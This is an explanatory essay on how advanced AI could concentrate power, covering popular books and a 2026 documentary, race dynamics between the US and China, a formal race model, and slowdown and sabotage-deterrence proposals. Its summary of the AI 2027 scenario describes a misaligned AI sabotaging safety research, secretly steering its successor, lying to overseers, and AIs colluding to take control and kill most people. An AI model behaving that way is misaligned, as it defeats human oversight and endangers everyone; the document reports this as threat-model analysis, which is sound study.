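# Concentration of power through advanced AI: states, money and a few owners in popular accounts and in the evidence

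## The popular accounts and the terms needed to judge them

Concentration of power through advanced AI is the prospect that AI will leave fewer and fewer people able to get what they want when everyone else resists. Most people meet the idea in books, films, essays and scenarios for a general audience. These popular accounts give three reasons for worry: states are racing each other to build advanced AI, the economy around it is fragile, and a few very rich people control the companies that make it.

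Six popular accounts cover most of the subject, and this paragraph describes four of them. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) follows the rise of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and likens the industry to a colonial empire that exploits other people's data, labour and land. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes the rivalry between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and how both came to depend on far larger companies. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI will soon automate AI research and that the United States must reach that point before China. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a hypothetical race of this kind month by month, with one ending in which a small committee controls the AI and another in which no human does.

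Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter. The pope tied it to the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on capital and labour. Piro's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* reports that it opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary* (2026) lists among its key ideas new forms of inequality, control and technological warfare, and a "civilisation of love" as the alternative to a "culture of power".

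### The AI Doc

The sixth account, the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), combines all three warnings, though unevenly. Hao and Kokotajlo appear in it. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his child would live in. The team spoke to roughly 140 people in advance, according to Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, and Roher then interviewed more than 40.

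Roher starts with people who think AI may kill everyone, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture. His wife asks him to find some hope, so he turns to enthusiasts such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the start-up Extropic. Another group, including the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Timnit Gebru, talks about faked videos, inequality and the resources that data centres use. Roher reaches the heads of the companies only after these groups. He wanted five and got three: Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The two richest of the five are missing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Elon Musk of xAI agreed but never showed up, as Brian Tallerico (2026) reports in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*.

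Leahy says the worst possible situation is several projects chasing human-level AI at the same time. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a US campaign group, makes the film's main argument. He argues that misuse will end in disaster if everyone releases everything, but that stopping would mean forgoing the benefits and would work only if every country agreed, including China, as Hassabis points out. Harris wants a narrow path between the two. In October 2026, on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said that the race changes once people fear a loss they would all share more than they fear losing to each other. Each side speeds up when the worst outcome is a rival's victory, but holding back starts to make sense when the worst outcome hits everyone and each side believes that the others see it the same way.

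The film also claims that the laboratory with the least safety wins, but this claim is weaker. In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who admired the film, objects that the claim assumes safety work makes a model less useful, which he says has not been true so far. The claim also assumes that the competitors are roughly level.

The popular accounts discuss money mainly in terms of jobs. The enthusiasts promise a society so rich that nobody has to work. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) complains that the film addresses only late and briefly the obvious problem that health insurers will still want payment from people who have lost their wages. Reviews of the film give little attention to whether the AI boom rests on sound finance. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* refers readers to Hao's book instead for OpenAI's precarious business.

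Roher treats advanced AI as the work of "five guys". Altman tells him that OpenAI makes AI safe by releasing it in steps and testing it, and that its lead helps it do this. Amodei wants government help with coordination, and Hassabis says that coordination has to be international. Altman's answer treats being ahead as a condition of being careful, and any rival could use the same reasoning to justify going faster. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, disagrees with Roher and expects the national security establishment to keep making the final decisions. Roher ends by urging viewers to call their member of Congress and press for an international treaty, which makes sense only if elected politicians can still overrule both the companies and the security agencies.

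Critics generally found the film timely and well connected. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted their complaints in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* and found that the most common was that Roher deferred to the people he interviewed. Screen Daily's review, *Roher and co-director Charlie Tyrell attempt to personalise this hot-button topic* (2026), called the film "toothless" compared with the tough questions in Roher's earlier film, *Navalny*. TheWrap's critic noted that the chief executives have an enormous financial stake in rapid adoption and that Roher never really engages with it. Tallerico wanted much more about class and wealth, since new technology of this kind has seldom reached everyone.

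The harshest verdict is in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026), co-written by one of the interviewees. They write that Roher seems to conclude that the chief executives hold all the power, then interviews them without checking anything his speakers tell him. Mowshowitz agrees that Roher did not press the executives but defends the choice, because Roher lacks the technical background for hard questions and a friendly conversation at least keeps people talking in earnest. That defence is fair as a judgement of filmmaking, but the interviews leave the third warning largely untested, because viewers learn little about what these men can do on their own authority or who could stop them.

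Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, thinks the film is far too kind to the pessimists. She disputes several of their claims, including Leahy's statement that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than AI does. She notes that competition, consumer protection, civil rights and employment law already apply to AI. Although she rejects the film's alarm about the technology, she shares its alarm about the AI race, and closes by warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "racing ahead".

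Such accounts are "popular" more in the audience they are meant for than in the size of the audience they reach. The film took $1,271,825 in American cinemas, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), which at ordinary ticket prices is about 100,000 people. It opened in 786 cinemas, earned half its total in the first weekend and took 61% less in the second. Netflix and other services have carried it since September 2026, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says hundreds of millions of people can now see it. That figure measures access rather than viewing, and it comes from an organisation whose founders appear in the film.

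### How North American news tells AI stories

Most of these accounts come from North America, and their gloom might partly reflect how North American media cover any subject. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to separate gloom about AI from this general style of coverage. They gathered 12,924 English-language articles that twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 turned up in the same search but were about other subjects, and served as a comparison.

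The researchers had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state each article's moral in one sentence, reduce the moral to a few keywords and rate the sentiment as negative, neutral or positive. They used eight versions of the request to keep its wording from determining the answers. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

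The morals of North American stories leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and away from prosperity, progress and cooperation. About 33% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at about 41%, compared with 15 to 25% elsewhere. North American AI stories were also more likely to contain at least one cautionary keyword, such as risk, safety or accountability. The gap with the other regions was 15.1 percentage points, but only 5.0 after the researchers adjusted for sentiment. They conclude that a general habit of negative reporting explains much, but not all, of the extra caution.

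The remaining gap may be too small. In the sentiment prompts they print, Piper and Pearman ask how a story represents AI rather than how bleak the whole story is, so the adjustment probably removes some real concern about AI along with the general gloom. Agreement between the two models on which keywords mattered most was also only weak to moderate. North American stories touching on politics were the most negative, while those on finance and semiconductors were generally positive. Up to late 2024, then, newspapers reflected the unease about politics in the films and books far more than any unease about chips and money. Negative coverage can be accurate, so none of this settles whether the warnings are right.

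### What the terms mean

The usual definition of power goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Stead and Hobbs adapt it in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where an actor has power to the extent that it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By this definition, a fortune or a very capable model counts as power only to the extent that it helps an actor get what it wants despite opposition. Power can be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).

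Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can get their way. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to disempower most people severely, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that earns a great deal from AI meets at most the first condition.

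Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers use "AGI" loosely. Engadget describes it as AI that can match and surpass human abilities, while Tallerico describes it as AI that no longer needs people and can operate on its own. The difference affects who holds power. A system can be as able as any expert and still do what its owner wants, in which case the owner gains the power. If the system acts for itself, the owner may lose power along with everyone else.

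Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI. It comes from chips in data centres. Unlike ideas or software, it depends on physical equipment, which a government can count, tax or stop at a border.

The popular accounts also mix up three sizes of power. Power over a market is the ability to set prices and terms or to keep rivals out. Power over a state is the ability to make its laws and command its police and army. Power over the world would mean that no other government, company or population could refuse the holder's demands. An invented scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, illustrates how much has to happen to get from one size to the next.

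In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, automates its own research and pulls ahead. Fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under one council, and Apex secures three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the president tries and fails to block a merger that would put 60% of the compute for US AI systems under one owner. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other economies have stagnated, and the council's decisions shape world markets.

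A different obstacle gives way at each stage: first competitors, then the presidency, then other countries. Such a story is easy to write, but 80,000 Hours itself expects people who are powerful today to fight hard to stay so, and thinks the path from seizing one institution to making every important decision in the world may be long. It also lists ways power might stay spread out: self-improving AI might stall and let laggards catch up, competition might make strong models widely available, or ordinary regulation might be enough.

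### How concentrated power is now

As a baseline, the same organisation puts the combined wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion, using figures from about September 2025. The world's households own several hundred trillion dollars, so the three men hold well under 1% of the total. Much of the three men's wealth is in shares, so the figure can date quickly.

No country produces more than about a quarter of world output. The United States has about that share at market exchange rates. If economists adjust for local prices, China has the largest share, at about a fifth. According to 80,000 Hours, a country would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined.

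Walmart, the largest company by revenue, took in $680 billion, equal to about 0.6% of a world economy of $110 trillion. Its true share is a good deal smaller, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while economic output counts only the value each business adds.

Narrow control of a state is already the norm, whereas no one has come close to controlling the world economy. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and a little over two billion live in electoral democracies.

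The warnings form a single chain of claims. Whoever builds the most capable AI first gains a lead that rivals cannot close, so companies and states race for it, above all the United States and China. The race requires chips, data centres and money on a scale that only a few can afford, and if the money runs out, even fewer competitors survive the collapse. AI then takes over the work that gave most people their income and bargaining power. The few people who control the leading companies use their wealth to influence government, and in the worst case a small group uses AI to seize control of a state.

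## Why being first in AI is thought to decide everything, and how that makes rivals race

The belief that whoever builds the most capable AI first will dominate everyone else depends on three steps. In the first, AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. In the second, a lead of a few months grows into a large gap in capability. In the third, the leader turns that gap into military and economic superiority before anyone can catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for these steps in *Situational Awareness*, while *AI 2027* presents them as a story. Even if the belief is false, it gives a government or company that holds it a reason to hurry and to take risks it would otherwise refuse.

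### How a lead of months could grow

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, one chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that AI could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. It would not need a robot body to replace them, he says, because they do almost all their work on computers: reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. A company could then run enough copies of the AI to equal perhaps 100 million researchers, whereas a leading laboratory had a few hundred when he wrote.

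Aschenbrenner expects this roughly millionfold increase in effort to make algorithmic progress only about ten times faster, because the AI researchers would still share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods that get more out of the same chips. He estimates that human researchers had been making chips about three times as productive each year through such methods. Ten years at that rate would make the same chips about 100,000 times as productive. He thinks automated researchers could achieve this in a year, and compares the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

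Automating AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that two companies are three months apart and that research runs ten times faster once a company has automated it. By the time the follower automates, three months after the leader, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays three months behind on the calendar, but that gap now equals 30 months of progress at the old pace.

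The gap widens further if the leader's research keeps accelerating. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine that by August 2027 the leading American company does AI research 25 times faster than humans alone could, while its Chinese rival, two months behind, does it ten times faster. Each month, the American company would then make 25 months of progress at the human-only pace, and the Chinese company ten.

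The 30-month figure is probably too high because the tenfold speed-up applies only to algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, that speed-up makes overall progress about five and a half times faster. A three-month lead then equals 16 to 17 months of progress at the old pace.

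The tenfold figure is a guess. Aschenbrenner thinks the most serious objection to it is the shortage of chips for experiments. He replies that researchers can test most ideas in small experiments, and that the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could save two-thirds to nine-tenths of the compute on most projects. He also accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, but expects this to delay the speed-up by only a couple of years.

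Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Aschenbrenner agrees, but thinks it would be a strange coincidence if a millionfold increase in effort were just enough to keep progress at its present speed. The counterargument he finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic machine learning researchers contribute so little to the leading companies' progress. If the reason is that they lack chips, that supports the objection about compute.

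Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, defend the first step on similar grounds. Their paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software improvements alone could make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips, so progress need not wait for new factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, extends the argument from AI to technology in general and foresees a century of progress in a decade. This claim is much bolder because most technology involves materials, machines and trials in the physical world.

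### From better AI to dominance

Aschenbrenner bases the military step of his argument on the 1991 Gulf War. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. A US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he adds, a few months might be enough.

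He expects economic dominance to follow once AI can also run robots. Robot factories would build more robots, the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and within a decade at most it would dwarf the economies of those behind. OpenAI, in *International security*, takes the related view that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons. But because this growth would take years, rivals would have time to copy the technology, strike bargains or interfere.

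The comparison with the Gulf War also leaves out production and training. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a country ahead in research has only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that some advantages need little manufacturing, above all hacking good enough to disable an opponent's forces. Hacking might well be the first of these advantages to arrive, but he offers no evidence that it could disable a whole military at once. He also had a financial interest in his thesis. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it.

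### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, so whoever has them can run it. OpenBrain pulls ahead again, but in September its researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. It appears to be sabotaging their safety research. With DeepCent two months behind, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

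In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's goals and becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the US president refuses because America is winning. Both countries then let their AIs direct factories and weapons programmes. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the AIs rather than either country, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

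In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes six to four to slow down and reassess. Outside experts join the safety team, question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the American lead disappears. The president restores it by closing the AI projects of five other American companies and selling most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence under a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials. The United States and China eventually make a deal, and the story ends with a world government that America effectively controls.

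Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present both endings as attempts at prediction and recommend neither. In a note later added to the *AI 2027* website, they wrote that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that the midpoints of their forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has also revised one of the story's main assumptions. Because several companies were still competing for first place in early 2026, its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only one month behind.

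The plot supports the idea of a growing lead better than the idea that a short lead wins everything, because in both endings neither country defeats the other simply by using a lead of a few months. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind at the end of 2027, yet by 2029 China is so heavily armed that the two sides negotiate. In the slowdown ending, America gives up the advantage of being first, then regains its lead because it has five times as much compute.

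### Whether a lead would last

Theft is the most direct threat to a lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner shares part of this worry, writing in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their methods or even a finished automated AI researcher. He concluded that the laboratories had to tighten security at once.

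In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model and gets it running, but still advances at only half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it has less compute. OpenBrain then closes most of its fast internet connections, which would make a second theft much slower because a model's weights fill several terabytes. Methods are much harder to protect, because many are simple enough for one employee to explain to another over dinner. Theft would therefore narrow a lead without always removing it, and would help most when the thief already has plenty of chips to build on what it stole.

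Physical production is a second obstacle. The political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, both cited by Rendall and colleagues, point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. *AI 2027* tries to quantify the delay. American factories make about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that converting a tenth of those factories would yield 100,000 robots a month. In their story, robot production reaches a million a month by the middle of 2028. They concede that no industry has ever converted factories so fast, but justify the speed by supposing that superintelligent AI directs every worker and supplier. This assumes that better management by an AI can remove the delays in construction and supply.

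Nuclear weapons pose the hardest problem for the idea of a decisive lead, since a country that can still destroy its rival's cities does not have to obey that rival. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this deterrent with better sensors that find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage the weapons, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Fearon disagrees, arguing in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025) that the defender could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. AI might also help the defender hide its weapons.

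Fearon's argument is more convincing for a short lead. An attacker would have to find and disable nearly every weapon at about the same time, without a realistic rehearsal, and a handful of surviving missiles could kill millions. Rendall and colleagues, who are less confident, object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can currently imagine it, and that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also point out that a country might act because it fears losing its deterrent, even if the deterrent would have survived, so the belief in a decisive lead is dangerous in a crisis whether or not it is true.

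### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to hurry. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

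A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 no matter who causes it. If another team succeeds, the value is 1 minus the team's enmity, which measures how much it minds someone else winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

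When two teams know each other's capability, the second team can overtake the leader only by setting its own safety slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety and Δ is the gap in capability between them. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what overtaking is worth to the second team on average. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team values that success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so conceding is worth s(1 − e).

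The second team gains by overtaking if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e, where s is the leader's safety, Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. If the leader is more careful than Δ/e, the second team will overtake it. The leader has no reason to be less careful than that, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at the maximum of 1 when its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

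With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. At that level, the second team's two options are worth about the same. Overtaking would require a safety of just under 0.2, so it is worth about 0.2. Conceding is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, overtaking would be worth about 0.4 and conceding only 0.3, so the second team would overtake. The second team never wins in the model, but the leader takes the risk because it knows it would otherwise be overtaken.

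| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead so that it can be careful, and in the formula safety does rise with the lead. But he also warns that a Chinese victory would put the survival of freedom and democracy at risk, and the more seriously people take that warning, the higher their enmity. Doubling both the lead and the enmity leaves the danger unchanged, as the first and third rows show. In *The AI Doc*, Tristan Harris hopes that people will come to fear a shared disaster more than a rival's success, which in this model would mean lower enmity.

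Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capability can be anywhere between 0 and 2, enmity is 1 and all teams know each other's capability, their formulas give an average risk of 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Halving the enmity cuts the two-team risk to 23%.

The most surprising result from Armstrong and colleagues is that the risk falls when teams know less about capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, it falls from 42% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither knows even that. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing gains too little from doing so. This complicates arms control, because inspectors reveal what each team can do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also destroy the trust that an agreement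 needs.

Nobody can measure a lead of 0.2 or an enmity of 0.5 in the real world, so the model's numbers are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that they ignore uncertainty about capability and safety, assume the same enmity between all teams and leave out the moves teams make as a race unfolds. Teams in the model also cannot steal from or attack each other, or sign a treaty.

Readers who discussed the paper in *AI arms race*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, also suggested adding a government regulator and an incentive to be safe, since an unsafe system may not work well. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection to *The AI Doc*. If safety work improves a product, a team can make it safer without falling behind, and the pressure to neglect safety in the paper's model weakens. That pressure would remain for precautions that take time and that customers do not notice, such as months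 of extra testing before a company uses an AI system for its own research.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues describe three ways in which a race between the United States and China could end badly. In the simplest, the country that starts the race loses it, and nothing guarantees that the United States would come first. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

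A race could also lead to war. AI speeds up military decisions, and a weaker power might let it control nuclear launches, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its own with the "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, and one side might not know that the other has already hacked its systems, so both might believe they would win. A country that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage also has a reason to attack before that happens.

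Rendall and colleagues do not consider a preventive war likely. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the other side's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take that risk again if they could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival country. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another possible trigger.

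Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control as the greatest danger. Racing leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. With several competitors, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. The argument assumes, like the model, that building AI with little regard for safety is faster and easier. It also assumes that a superintelligence might pursue harmful goals, which Rendall and colleagues call uncertain. They think the possible harm is so great that governments should act anyway.

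Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous, which is why he wants a lead of two years rather than two months. The leader could use part of that lead to work on safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues reply that for his plan to work, China would have to let America win the race rather than go to war. America would then have to pressure or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and would have to care enough about safety to slow down. They add that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

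Aschenbrenner considers the alternative, an international treaty, fanciful. Each side would be tempted to break it, because a few months of cheating could bring permanent superiority. Rendall and colleagues also see obstacles to a treaty, and would start with the easier step of sharing what each country learns about safety. Each has a reason to share, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs little trust and no inspectors, but it does not stop anyone from going faster.

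### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed another way out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence has a reason to stop the project, because the rival may either keep control of the system and dominate everyone or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The government could spy on the project, secretly tamper with it, launch cyberattacks on it or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence.

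In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. The race model describes the same temptation. The threat of sabotage is meant to reduce it, because a team that takes the risk can no longer expect to gain the advantage of being first.

For the threat to work, a government must notice the dash in time and be able and willing to stop it. Critics doubt all three conditions. Progress in AI is hard to measure from outside, and much of it is software, which spy satellites cannot see. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little immediate damage because China has cut its data centres off from outside networks, and a year later sabotage has slowed the Chinese project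 by 40% without stopping it.

Bombing would be more effective but harder to threaten credibly. Rendall and colleagues, who cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) among other critiques, find it hard to imagine one nuclear power starting a war with another over research that looks harmless. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an unmistakable attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a government to strike early, on evidence the other side can dispute. The proposal could still discourage an open national project in one huge data centre, but it offers much less protection against gradual progress spread over many sites.

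### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

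The waiting period targets the way a lead grows. In the earlier example, research ran ten times faster once AI did it. If one company waited 90 days and its rival did not, the rival would make progress that once took 30 months, while the company would make only about three months' worth. If both waited, neither would lose ground. This explains why the head of a leading company might ask for a law instead of simply waiting, a preference the race model also predicts.

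Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason the effect is so small is that research at Anthropic and its competitors continues in the meantime.

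The episode fits the model fairly well, because Anthropic slowed down only a little by itself and asked the government to make everyone else slow down too. But it is weak evidence, because outsiders cannot tell how large Anthropic's lead was or how much it minded losing it. Anthropic might also have chosen the delay without any concern for the public, since better security protects its own secrets. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He has a point to the extent that a rule slowing all companies equally would also preserve their ranking.

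Some of the people behind *AI 2027* want a much longer slowdown. Their July 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends an agreement among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. He and his co-authors argue that this would reduce the concentration of power in a few countries and companies, as well as the risk of losing control. A three-month lead stays worth about three months if research never speeds up, which supports the claim about concentration of power. Slower research also slightly weakens Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, because a country that broke the agreement early would need longer to get far ahead, and inspectors would have more time to notice.

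## Whether the United States and China are racing, and who promotes the idea

Aschenbrenner and many officials in Washington assume that China is racing the United States to AGI. That assumption combines three claims: that Chinese AI is nearly as good as American AI, that both governments are trying to reach AGI first, and that each acts as if the other is trying. One can be true without the others. For example, the two countries could have equally good models while neither government aims at AGI, or one government could rush to reach AGI before a rival that isn't trying to build it.

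### How far Chinese models lag behind

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, placed it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead, which some experts had put at three years or more in 2022, seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, and Alibaba had just announced a strong model of its own. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China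 Chamber of Commerce). But by mid-September K3 had slipped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

A ranking gives the order of the models but not the distance between them. Researchers usually measure that distance in months, by asking how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The estimate depends heavily on the tests used. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' index, more than half of which consists of coding and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. It was four to five months behind on preliminary results for an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many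 benchmarks, or standard tests, and adjusts for their difficulty. The lag on that index was six months when comparing the two countries' long-run trends instead of single models.

Developers also tend to publish the test results that favor their models. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

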